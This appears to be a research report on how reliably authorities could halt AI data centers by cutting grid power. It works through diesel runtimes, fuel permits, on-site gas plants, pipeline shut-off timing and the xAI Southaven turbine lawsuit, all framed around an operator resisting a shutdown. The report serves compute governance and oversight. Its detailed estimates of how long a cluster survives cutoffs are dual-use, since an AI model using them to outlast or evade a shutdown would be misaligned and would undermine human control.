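The Iberian blackout is the best evidence that generators at many sites will start and run for most of a day. The only evidence for longer runs comes from the hurricanes, and the sites involved used a tiny fraction of 100 MW. In all three cases, the authorities were trying to restore power. An operator resisting a shutdown could not count on the same cooperation from fuel suppliers, repair firms or its own staff.

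### Deliveries and old fuel

Data centers commonly contract with fuel suppliers for emergency deliveries. In *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, Kelly argues that such promises mean very little in a regional crisis. He works for Enchanted Rock, which sells gas-fueled backup power and so gains if diesel looks unreliable, but the worry is reasonable. Another installment of the company's series describes dozens of data centers calling the same fuel terminals at once, in competition with hospitals and water treatment plants. Each loading rack at a terminal fills one truck at a time, which takes 10 to 20 minutes.

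Those loading times would not be a serious obstacle for a single disconnected site. The 100 MW cluster's twenty trucks a day would occupy one rack for about three to seven hours, and the terminal, the roads and the other customers would still have power. A 1 GW site would be harder to supply, since its 200 trucks a day would keep up to three racks busy around the clock. Cutting off many sites at once might also strain the national fuel supply. Cost would probably not stop the operator either. At an assumed $5 a gallon, the 100 MW cluster would burn $840,000 of diesel a day, which is a lot for electricity but little compared with the value of the chips.

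Cutting grid power therefore does not by itself force a data center to stop by a fixed time. With continued fuel deliveries, a data center can run for weeks. Without them, a typical site can run for one to three days at full load, or for a week or more at a tenth of its computing.

Old fuel could shorten the generators' run. Diesel slowly breaks down in storage, and water in a tank lets microbes grow and clog filters. Operators test the fuel and "polish" it by pumping it through filters and back into the tank. The European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020) sets out technical parameters for polishing and storage. A 24-hour store is gone after a day at full load, and any fuel trucked in after that is fresh. Contaminated fuel would therefore be most likely to cause trouble in the first day or two, possibly in many engines at once if their tanks were all filled from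 the same delivery.

### Limits in air permits

Diesel exhaust is harmful to breathe, so backup generators need air permits, and many permits limit their use. The US federal standard for emergency diesel engines does not limit running hours in a real emergency, and it allows up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Operators have a good reason to stay in the emergency category because, according to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Diesel Generators*, smaller backup-only systems that run less than 100 hours a year can get through permitting quickly, while large plants meant to run more continuously can take three to six years from concept to operation.

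Regulators have to estimate how much an emergency engine might pollute in a bad year. A permit filing for 15 generators, published by the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet, follows federal guidance and assumes 500 hours of running a year, or almost 21 days nonstop. The figure is for calculating emissions and does not by itself require anyone to stop at 500 hours.

Some permits set a fixed limit. One from Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, limits a site's generators to 927,643 gallons of diesel in any 12 months, so that the site doesn't need a more demanding class of federal permit. The clause contains no exception for emergencies. Under the same cap, the 100 MW cluster could run at full load on diesel for five and a half days a year.

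In April 2026, the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity (2026) petitioned the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator to define "emergency" narrowly for data center generators and to require operators to follow limits on running them even during emergencies.

Regulators wrote these rules with storms and equipment failures in mind, and it is unclear whether a government-ordered power cut would count as an emergency. (Governments can also order backup generators to run when the grid is short of power.) Even a site that had clearly used up its allowance would not stop automatically, because regulators normally enforce permit limits through fines and court orders. An operator already defying a shutdown order might pay the fines and keep running.

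## On-site gas plants and the pipelines that feed them

An on-site gas plant receives fuel continuously through a pipeline, so unlike a diesel generator, it isn't limited by the fuel in a tank. It can supply a data center for years if the gas keeps flowing and staff maintain the machines. Cutting the grid connection would not halt a site whose plant is large enough and can run independently of the grid (island operation), but not every plant meets both conditions.

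### Turbines, piston engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. Manufacturers design industrial turbines for ground use and adapt aircraft-derived ones from jet engines. Some of both kinds fit on truck trailers, and rental companies keep fleets of them. xAI got its first Memphis cluster running within months by renting such turbines. A large combined-cycle plant adds a boiler and a steam turbine to get more electricity from the exhaust heat.

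Piston engines work like car engines, though an 11 MW unit can be more than 45 feet long. The smaller, faster ones are closely related to the diesel engines that data centers already use for backup. Fuel cells generate electricity from natural gas without burning it. They strip hydrogen from the gas and combine it with oxygen across a ceramic layer, which also produces water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy has nearly all the data center orders for fuel cells.

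The sizes and times in the table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Cold start to full output | Delivery in late 2025 | Efficiency | Units for 100 MW, without spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | About 20 minutes | 12 to 36 months | About 35% | 7 of 16.5 MW |
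| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 5 to 10 minutes | 18 to 36 months | Somewhat higher | 3 of 34 MW |
| Small piston engine | 3 to 5 MW | About 10 minutes | 15 to 24 months | About 40% | 23 of 4.5 MW |
| Large piston engine | 7 to 20 MW | About 10 minutes | 15 to 24 months, plus up to 10 to install | About 40% | 10 of 11 MW |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Not published | Weeks to install | 49 to 57% | 308 |
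| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | 30 minutes or more | Several years, plus about 2 to build | Over 60% | 1, mostly idle |

Engineers usually state efficiency as a heat rate, the fuel energy a machine needs for each unit of electricity. A 16.5 MW turbine at a data center in Sterling, Virginia, burns 161 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour, according to its air permit from the state's Department of Environmental Quality (Virginia DEQ, 2023). That is 9.8 million Btu per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour equals 3.41 million Btu, so the turbine turns about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

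Delivery times have since grown. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a buyer ordering a new turbine now has to wait until after 2030. Some companies resell their places in the queue, and one buyer paid 46% above the original price, including all costs. Other buyers have turned to piston engines, which utilities rarely want.

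Developers pay these prices mainly because a grid connection would take even longer. In Northern Virginia a new data center can wait up to seven years for one, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*, a profile of the Sterling site. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. They estimate that the same gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, enough to pay for the plant in less than three weeks. That revenue estimate is very optimistic and comes from a firm that sells research on this industry. But in the earlier report, Pandey and colleagues estimated that renting out the computing would earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, and at that rate the plant would still cost only about half a year's revenue.

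Many developers intend to use gas only as "bridge power" until the utility connects them, after which the plant becomes the backup. These sites would be harder to halt than ordinary grid-connected ones, because their backup would run on piped gas instead of a day or two of diesel.

### When the grid connection opens

Suppose the utility disconnects the 100 MW cluster while its gas plant is running. The site's controls first have to detect the loss. The utility's breaker may send them a signal. If it doesn't, protective relays monitor for voltage or frequency changes that are faster than normal on a large grid. The site then opens its own breaker to avoid sending power into lines that repair crews believe are dead, and to prevent the grid from reconnecting while it and the plant are out of sync.

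From then on, the plant's output has to match the site's load. If the load is larger, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it is smaller, they speed up. In the first moments, before any control reacts, the frequency changes at this rate:

change in hertz per second = 60 × (output − load) ÷ (2 × H × S)

Output and load are in megawatts, and S is the rated capacity of the generators that are running. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the energy in the spinning parts could sustain output at that capacity. Three seconds is a reasonable assumption for a gas plant.

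The result depends mostly on how much power the site was taking from the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe several ways to combine a plant with a grid connection. Scaled to the 100 MW cluster, they look like this:

| Arrangement | Gas capacity | Role of the grid | Effect of disconnection at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 25 MW | Supplies the other 75 MW | The site loses three-quarters of its power |
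| Plant-led | 120 MW | Supplies part of the load or stands by | The plant can take over if enough machines are running |
| Export-only | More than 100 MW | Buys the surplus | The plant has to reduce its output quickly |
| Off-grid | 120 MW or more | None | None, since there is no connection to open |

In the grid-led case, a 75 MW shortfall on 25 MW of generators would lower the frequency by 30 hertz per second. The generators would disconnect to protect themselves within a fraction of a second unless the site shed most of its load first. In the plant-led case, with 120 MW of generators running, losing the 25 MW from the grid would lower the frequency by about 2 hertz per second. A battery would have roughly a second to respond before the frequency became dangerously low, which is enough time.

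Plants that sell power to the grid have the opposite problem of too much output when they are disconnected. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. If the grid connection were cut with both at full power, the plant would have to reduce its output by almost a third within moments or its turbines would overspeed and shut down. The two deals of this kind that Texas had approved by then also let the grid operator claim the plant's full output for the public grid at 30 minutes' notice. The data center must then reduce its load or switch to its backup, so the clause doesn't require computing to stop.

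After the first seconds, the plant needs enough spare capacity to survive the failure of one of its machines. Pandey and colleagues give two designs for a 200 MW site. One has 26 piston engines of 11 MW each, of which 23 normally run at about 80% of capacity. If one stops, the other 22 can make up the difference. The other design has nine turbines of 30 MW each, of which seven normally run at about 95%. If one stops, the remaining six can deliver only 180 MW until an eighth starts. Covering the missing 20 MW for ten minutes would take 3.3 MWh of battery storage.

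Without the grid, the plant also has to supply the large surge of current that flows into a short circuit, because ordinary breakers rely on that surge to detect the fault. Turbines and engines can deliver five to ten times their rated current, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Batteries and fuel cells connect through electronics that limit their current to about 1.2 to 2 times the rated level, so a site running on them alone might fail to isolate a damaged circuit. A synchronous condenser, a heavy spinning machine that generates no power, can provide both the surge and some inertia.

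An islanded plant must also absorb the power swings of AI training. Malik quotes Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive whose company makes equipment for managing such swings, as saying that an AI site can briefly draw 50% more than its design capacity. For the 100 MW cluster, that would be a spike to 150 MW. Liberty Energy, a supplier of gas power, says its data center clients install batteries with an average of half the power of their gas plants, which would be about enough to cover that spike. Fuel cells respond slowly and depend on supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very fast. At the ratio Holbrook and colleagues give, 100 MW of fuel cells would need about 67 MW of supercapacitors, slightly more than the largest existing installation of 58 MW.

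A plant built to run alone has all this equipment, along with a way to restart itself. Turbines need outside power to start, so the Sterling site has two diesel generators just to start them. A plant built to run beside the grid may have none of this equipment. As a safety measure, its relays may even shut the generators down when the grid connection is lost. The batteries and diesel generators would then take over, as they would at any other site. But Pandey and colleagues note that developers of bridge-power sites in Memphis and in Abilene, Texas, saved money by leaving out the diesel backup. Without it, the cluster would halt once the batteries ran out if the gas plant tripped and could not restart.

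Even a plant designed to run without the grid will probably fail more often than the grid does. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, which allows about 88 or 9 hours of downtime a year, respectively. They expect a grid connection to cut that downtime tenfold. Actual performance may be worse than planned. Malik cites an unnamed person in data center finance who said some sites are running only about 80% of the time. But these outages would do little to help an authority stop a dangerous system, because even those sites would still be running most of the time.

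The cluster's 23 piston engines would also need about 100 minor services a year, or two a week, if each needs one every 2,000 hours, the figure Pandey and colleagues use. This is routine work for a staffed site with a stock of parts. Without technicians or deliveries, the plant would lose capacity over weeks and months, too slowly to help shut down the cluster in an emergency.

### The gas a 100 MW cluster burns

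At a heat rate of 9 to 10 million Btu per MWh, the cluster needs:

100 MW × 24 hours × 9 to 10 million Btu per MWh = 21,600 to 24,000 million Btu a day

A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so this is roughly 21 to 23 million cubic feet a day for 100 MW. Piston engines need a little less. Holbrook and colleagues report a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day at a Texas campus, enough for about 750 MW of engines, or 20 million per 100 MW. Fuel cells would need only 14 to 16 million for the same output.

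A site can't easily store this much gas. At ordinary pressure, a day's supply of 22 million cubic feet would fill about 250 Olympic swimming pools. Diesel with the same energy, about 168,000 gallons, would fill a quarter of one pool. Compressing the gas reduces its volume but requires thick steel vessels. Some suppliers truck compressed gas to data centers that are waiting for a pipeline. If each trailer holds 400,000 cubic feet, the cluster would need 55 trailers a day.

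Almost every large gas plant therefore depends on a pipeline, and being close to one does not guarantee a supply. The operator needs a firm contract, which reserves a maximum amount of gas per day. A pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible contracts when demand is high. Authorities can also learn more about a plant from its gas contracts than from its permits. The Texas campus has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times what its contracted gas could run.

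If someone closed a valve upstream, the plant would not stop right away, because the gas already in the pipe is under pressure. The usable amount is approximately:

usable gas = volume of the pipe × drop in pressure ÷ atmospheric pressure

For example, a branch line 16 inches wide and 10 miles long has an internal volume of about 67,000 cubic feet. If its pressure can fall from 800 to 400 pounds per square inch before the plant stops, it can release about 1.8 million cubic feet of gas, enough to run the cluster for two hours. A 1 GW site would use that up in 12 minutes. A hundred miles of 36-inch pipeline could supply the cluster for about four days if nobody else drew from it, though other customers normally would. How long the gas lasts therefore depends mostly on how far the valve is from the plant. Turbines usually need gas at higher pressure than piston engines, so they would stop sooner.

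Some sites can run longer after the pipeline stops by storing liquefied natural gas or diesel. Liquefied gas takes up about one six-hundredth of the volume of ordinary gas, so a day's supply for the cluster would be about 270,000 gallons, or 27 truckloads of 10,000 gallons. It has to stay at around −260°F and slowly boils away, so it is awkward to keep for a rare emergency. Dual-fuel machines can switch to diesel when the gas fails. They remove the need for separate backup generators but burn diesel about as fast as those generators would, so typical tanks again last one to three days.

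A data center with an on-site gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of a power line. Closing the branch that feeds only that site would not affect its neighbors, just like disconnecting a single customer from the grid, but it would take longer to stop the data center. For the cluster, the gas in the line might last two hours and the diesel another day or two. A site with two separate gas feeds would keep both its plant and its backup until both feeds were closed.

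### Twenty-four hours on diesel in Virginia

In July 2026, Vantage Data Centers' VA2 site in Sterling, Virginia, lost its gas plant for a day. The site is nearly the size of the 100 MW cluster. Cleanview lists 96 MW of computing equipment and eight 16.5 MW turbines, which have a combined capacity of 132 MW and draw gas from an underground pipeline along the site. *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026) calls it the only data center in Virginia that powers itself. It has no grid connection, so the utility can't shut it down by cutting its power.

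Vantage confirmed that a power failure forced it to run its backup diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, from July 16 to 17 (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* adds that the failure took the gas turbines offline. Neither report gives the cause. A spare turbine would not have helped if a loss of gas, a fault in shared equipment or something similar had disabled all eight turbines at once.

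The permit allows 49 emergency generators of 2.75 MW each, about 135 MW in total, so the backup is slightly larger than the gas plant. It is unclear from the reports how much of the computing continued, but the outage shows that a site of this size can lose its entire primary plant and run on diesel for a day. A deliberate gas cutoff might have much the same effect.

A resident measured the noise at 60 decibels, above the county's nighttime limit of 55, and left home because of the fumes. Wildfire smoke was already making the air unhealthy. When he complained, the director of Virginia DEQ replied that the agency had no authority to stop the diesel generators, because Vantage was responding to an emergency that had taken its main power source offline.

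The permit limits each emergency generator to 500 hours of operation a year and all the site's diesels together to 685,325 gallons of fuel in any 365 days. At a full 100 MW, the diesels would reach the fuel limit in about four days, and the July outage would have used about a quarter of it. The permit defines an emergency as a sudden event, not reasonably foreseeable, in which conditions beyond the operator's control cut off its main power source. An operator that lost its gas after defying a shutdown order would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable.

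Another Virginia DEQ document reports that Vantage intends to shut down VA2's turbines and switch the site to grid power as soon as it can. Like most other sites in the area, VA2 would then have only batteries and diesel if it were disconnected from the grid.

New sites of this kind may also become rarer in Virginia. WVTF's *Natural gas and the data center power draw* (2026) reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger has issued an executive order limiting how much gas-fired power data centers can generate on site. Stephen Haner, of the Jefferson Forum, objected that Virginia had already approved about 10,200 natural gas generators at data centers, with a capacity of 26 GW. He was probably counting diesel generators, since his figures average 2.5 MW per generator, the typical size of a backup diesel, and are hard to reconcile with Wittenberg's finding that only one site powers itself.

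### The refused pipeline in New Mexico

In the same month, a state official in New Mexico refused for the second time to let a pipeline company cross state land to reach Project Jupiter, a data center campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Doña Ana County. The campus would have 1.3 GW of computing equipment and 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Its gas would come through the Green Chile pipeline, a $60 million branch about 17 miles long that would carry 400 million cubic feet a day, nearly twenty times what the 100 MW cluster needs.

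Most of the route crosses federal and private land. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) reports that the company, Energy Transfer, asked the state for a lease on only 0.63 miles. The State Land Office rejected the request on March 20, saying the lease was not in the interest of the state's land trust, and told the company to find another route. Federal officials were much more willing to allow the pipeline. KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, used emergency powers to complete in 14 days an environmental review that would normally take a year. The bureau approved about 16 miles of the route in May.

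Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused the pipeline a second time in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would receive, according to D'Ammassa's *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (2026). She also argued that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors and do nothing for state lands, according to KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026).

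The pipeline was supposed to be in service by August 15, but on August 14 the company moved the date to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas later, in April or May 2027, because federal energy regulators still have to approve the pipeline. To meet the February date, the regulators would have to act faster than in any comparable case Holbrook and colleagues found.

Air permits also delayed the project. The developer first planned gas turbines in two separate plants, each with a nitrogen oxide limit just below the 250 tons a year that would trigger a stricter federal review. After 7,155 public comments, it withdrew its permit applications for the turbines in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceedings in August. In mid-September, it rejected two challenges to the project and let the proceedings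 resume, as KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports.

The state's refusal to lease less than a mile of land helped delay the power supply of one of the largest planned AI sites in the country, without any new law about AI. It had this effect because the pipeline had not been built yet. Cutting off a working pipeline would mean revoking rights that a company already holds or ordering it to stop serving a customer, and both are legally harder than declining to sign a lease. The state may also be unable to block the route permanently. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company with federal approval for a pipeline can take the land it needs from an unwilling state, as long as it pays.

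## The xAI plants in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI runs two large clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed gas turbines for both because the local grid could not supply them soon enough. Colossus 1 began on trailer-mounted turbines and later got a large grid supply. Colossus 2 depends on a much bigger gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A lawsuit over that plant gives some idea of how quickly a court can stop one. (SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.)

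### Colossus 1

xAI chose a vacant factory in Memphis in March 2024 and had a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running there within months. A cluster of that size needs roughly 140 to 150 MW, including cooling and losses. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, could at first deliver only about 50 MW. Turbines on trailers made up the difference, and satellite images showed them on the site from June 2024.

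In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), one of the two legal groups behind the later Southaven lawsuit, counted 35 turbines from the air, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. None had an air permit. By then xAI was doubling the cluster to about 200,000 chips. At the same power per chip, the larger cluster would draw 270 to 300 MW, so the turbines could in principle have run the whole site without the grid.

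The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the city utility, approved 150 MW of grid power for the site in November 2024, and a new substation began delivering it in May 2025. xAI also installed about 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of about 247 MW.

SELC counted 35 turbines on the site and the county later permitted 15, so the two figures don't conflict. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) still attributes "at least 35" to SELC, but this is probably the 2025 count.

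### The Southaven plant

On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the company's plans for gas turbines in Southaven. Four days later, the regulator replied that the turbines needed no air permit. Drawing on emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants, the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against xAI states that three turbines were on the site by August 1 and 18 were operating by early November.

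According to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026), xAI built the plant because the grid couldn't deliver enough power on xAI's timeline. The plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to a data center about a mile away in Tennessee, so the two are under different state governments.

Published counts of the turbines range from 18 to 69, mostly because xAI kept adding more. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes six new turbines in a satellite photo taken on April 14, the day the NAACP sued. Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines so it naturally added more* reports that xAI added 19 between late March and early May, presumably including those six. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a count that Reuters took from the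 regulators' correspondence.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | xAI's consultants, in the NAACP's complaint |
| January to early April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | The NAACP's complaint |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Not given | The NAACP's brief |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | Not given | Gizmodo |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Not given | Stanciuc |
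| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Gaffney, from the regulator's count |

The figure of 69 that appeared in news reports in October dates from July. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, a response to a government motion filed in mid-June, gave the number as 59. The Reuters figure may therefore have been several weeks old when it appeared, which would leave time for ten more turbines to arrive.

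The complaint's total of 495 MW is probably too low. It lists 14 of the turbines at 13 MW each and the other 13 at 22 to 25 MW each, but at those ratings the first 18 would fall well short of the 400.5 MW that xAI's consultants reported. The 42 turbines added between the complaint's count and the July count were larger, averaging about 30 MW each and adding about 1,280 MW in total.

The data firm Cleanview counted 1,498 MW operating across both sites in mid-2026, less than the July figure for Southaven alone. If the 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1 supplied 247 MW of that, about 1,250 MW remains for Southaven. At 30 MW for each added turbine, Southaven would have had about 52 turbines, between the May and July counts. Cleanview's total may also be lower because it left out turbines that were on the site but not yet running. A thermal image from October 31, 2025, showed at least nine of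 the 18 turbines in operation, so a site can generate much less power than its installed turbines could produce.

### Capacity against load

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports plans for about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in four Colossus buildings. It also quotes Musk's prediction of about 1.2 million chips of that generation at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. Meta's 150 MW site with 83,000 slightly older chips uses about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate:

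860,000 chips × 1.8 kW = about 1,550 MW

1,200,000 chips × 1.8 kW = about 2,160 MW

Both results are rough and probably a little low, since the GB300 uses more power than Meta's chips. The July fleet could carry the smaller load with nearly 90% of its capacity running, leaving only a modest reserve for breakdowns, but it could not carry the larger load. The cluster was still growing in July, so its actual load was probably lower than either figure.

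xAI plans to replace the turbines. The regulator issued a permit on March 11, 2026, for a different fleet at Southaven, which TecnoAndroid describes as 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reports that removing the temporary turbines will take a year.

The permanent plant would be smaller than the fleet it replaces. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, it could run about 670,000 chips, so a cluster of 860,000 would need roughly another 350 MW from the grid or from additional generators. If that power came from the grid, cutting the grid connection would affect the cluster more after the switch to the permanent plant than in mid-2026, although the plant could still power most of the chips.

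### Losing the grid, the gas or both

The effects of cutting off either site are a matter of inference from these capacities. For Colossus 1, suppose the load is 300 MW, half of it from the grid and half from the 15 permitted turbines, all of them running. If the utility disconnected the site, the turbines would suddenly be 150 MW short. With the three-second inertia constant assumed for the 100 MW cluster, the frequency would fall by about 6 hertz per second:

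60 × 150 ÷ (2 × 3 × 247) = 6.1 hertz per second

The batteries would have just enough power to cover the gap if they were charged and responded within a fraction of a second. The turbines could then increase their output to 247 MW, leaving 53 MW for the batteries. If the batteries store 300 MWh, enough for two hours at full power, they could supply 53 MW for more than five hours. After that, the operator would have to switch off about 18% of the load, and the rest could run for as long as gas arrived.

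If Colossus 1 lost its gas supply but kept its grid connection, the batteries could replace the turbines for two hours. After that, half of the cluster could keep running on the 150 MW from the substation. The utility planned a second substation of the same size, which would let the grid carry the full load.

Losing both supplies would be much more serious, because the developers of bridge-power sites in Memphis reportedly left out diesel backup to save money. The batteries could carry at most half of the 300 MW load for about two hours, and only if the site's controls disconnected the other half almost immediately.

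At Colossus 2, the grid connection probably matters less. The Southaven plant had enough capacity in July to run most or all of the cluster, so cutting the grid connection might barely interrupt the computing. This assumes that the plant can run as an island, meaning without a connection to the grid. Trailer-mounted turbines often power places that have no grid, so xAI could have set the plant up this way, but there is no way to tell from the turbine counts whether it did.

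A loss of gas would affect Colossus 2 far more. At full output, the July fleet would burn roughly 370 to 410 million cubic feet a day, about as much as the planned pipeline for Project Jupiter would carry. The grid could not replace the fleet's power, and diesel backup would take hundreds of generators. Without them, most of the cluster would stop once the gas left in the pipes and the batteries ran out, which would probably take between minutes and a few hours with a fleet this large. Losing the grid too would stop the rest.

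The utility can therefore cut off the less important of the data center's two power supplies. Regulators and courts hold most of the authority over the turbines, and the NAACP has asked a court to use its authority.

### The dispute over "mobile" turbines

The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines in its complaint could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, far above the 250-ton threshold for stricter federal review. The Clean Air Act generally requires a plant that large to get a permit before construction starts, but Mississippi's regulator exempted the turbines. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

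The NAACP argues that mobile sources are machines that pollute while they move, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. A federal standard counts a turbine as stationary, even if it is mounted on a vehicle, unless it is self-propelled or meant to be propelled while it works. Mississippi's rules list 15 exemptions, and none covers temporary equipment. The complaint also cites concrete pads, transformers and gas lines at the site as signs that xAI planned to stay.

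According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also rejected the mobile-source argument in January 2026. The state continued to defend the exemption. Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that the state let some turbines stay another five months because the permanent turbines were late.

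Judge Debra Brown, who is hearing the lawsuit, rejected the mobile-source argument on October 30. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but did not consider the court bound by it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Her ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

The exemption saved xAI a lot of time. The company applied for the permanent fleet's permit on August 22, 2025, and got it less than seven months later. If the trailer-mounted turbines had needed a similar permit, Colossus 2 would probably have had to do without them until spring 2026. Instead, 18 were running by November 2025.

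### How fast the court has moved

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters but requires 60 days' notice for many of these suits. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled a hearing on the request for August 24, 110 days later.

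The federal government entered the case on xAI's side. On June 15, the Department of Justice argued in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, so the government could end a citizen suit it opposed. The department also warned that shutting off power to Grok, xAI's chatbot, would threaten national security. In an attached declaration, a senior Pentagon official said limits on the model's energy supply would severely affect many military tools. Mississippi's governor said a shutdown would harm the state's economy.

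xAI filed its own motion to dismiss. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) summarizes its argument that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional.

On October 19, Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments declined to enforce the law. On October 30, 199 days after the NAACP sued, she rejected xAI's motion. She had still not ruled on the injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

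An appeal could add more delay. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on November 30 that the government had asked for permission to appeal the October 19 ruling. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

xAI more than doubled the number of turbines at the plant before the court made either ruling, from 33 on the day the NAACP sued to 69 by July.

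Fines would probably not stop xAI from running the turbines. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate of AI data center revenue that matches Pandey and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, 495 MW would bring in about $14 million to $16 million a day, around a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $3.4 million a day, a serious cost but still well below the revenue.

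The case is a poor guide to how fast a court would act in an AI emergency, because the NAACP is suing over months of pollution and the state and federal governments oppose the suit. A court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days if it sees an immediate danger, and a government trying to stop a cluster might also have emergency powers. But the Pentagon's declaration shows that a government may depend on a system that others want to stop.

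That dependence could still affect the injunction. Brown wrote in her October 19 ruling that she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant. To grant an injunction, however, she has to weigh the NAACP's chances of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the harm to each side and the public interest. Her ruling on mobile sources makes it more likely that the NAACP will win, but xAI and the government can raise national security again when she weighs the public interest.

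## Data centers beside nuclear plants

Most big American reactors depend on the public grid and shut down when they lose it, even though one load of fuel can run a large reactor for 18 to 24 months. When that happens, a data center beside one has to rely on the same batteries and diesel as any other.

### Direct supply and delivered power

News reports describe two different arrangements as a data center "powered by" a nuclear plant. In a direct-supply deal, a cable runs from the plant to the data center without crossing the public grid. In a delivered-power deal, the plant feeds the grid and the data center draws from it, possibly hundreds of miles away. The contract sets who pays for the plant's output but doesn't change the wiring.

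Amazon's deal at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania originally called for the plant to supply data centers directly. In March 2024, the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, sold Amazon a neighboring data center campus for $650 million and agreed to supply it with up to 960 MW. The plant's two reactors have a combined output of about 2,500 MW. Its agreement with the grid operator PJM already allowed 300 MW of direct load, and PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to approve an increase to 480 MW.

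The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying for it. They estimated that other customers could pay as much as $140 million more a year. FERC refused the increase in November 2024 by two votes to one, because PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. The decision did not ban direct supply, and the 300 MW allowance remained.

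Talen and Amazon restructured the deal in June 2025. Amazon will buy up to 1,920 MW from the plant through 2042, but the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, will deliver it to the campus over the grid. The utility could then disconnect the campus without disconnecting the reactors. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) uses the term "electrically proximate" for large loads like this, which have their own grid connection but are no more than about two substations from a power plant.

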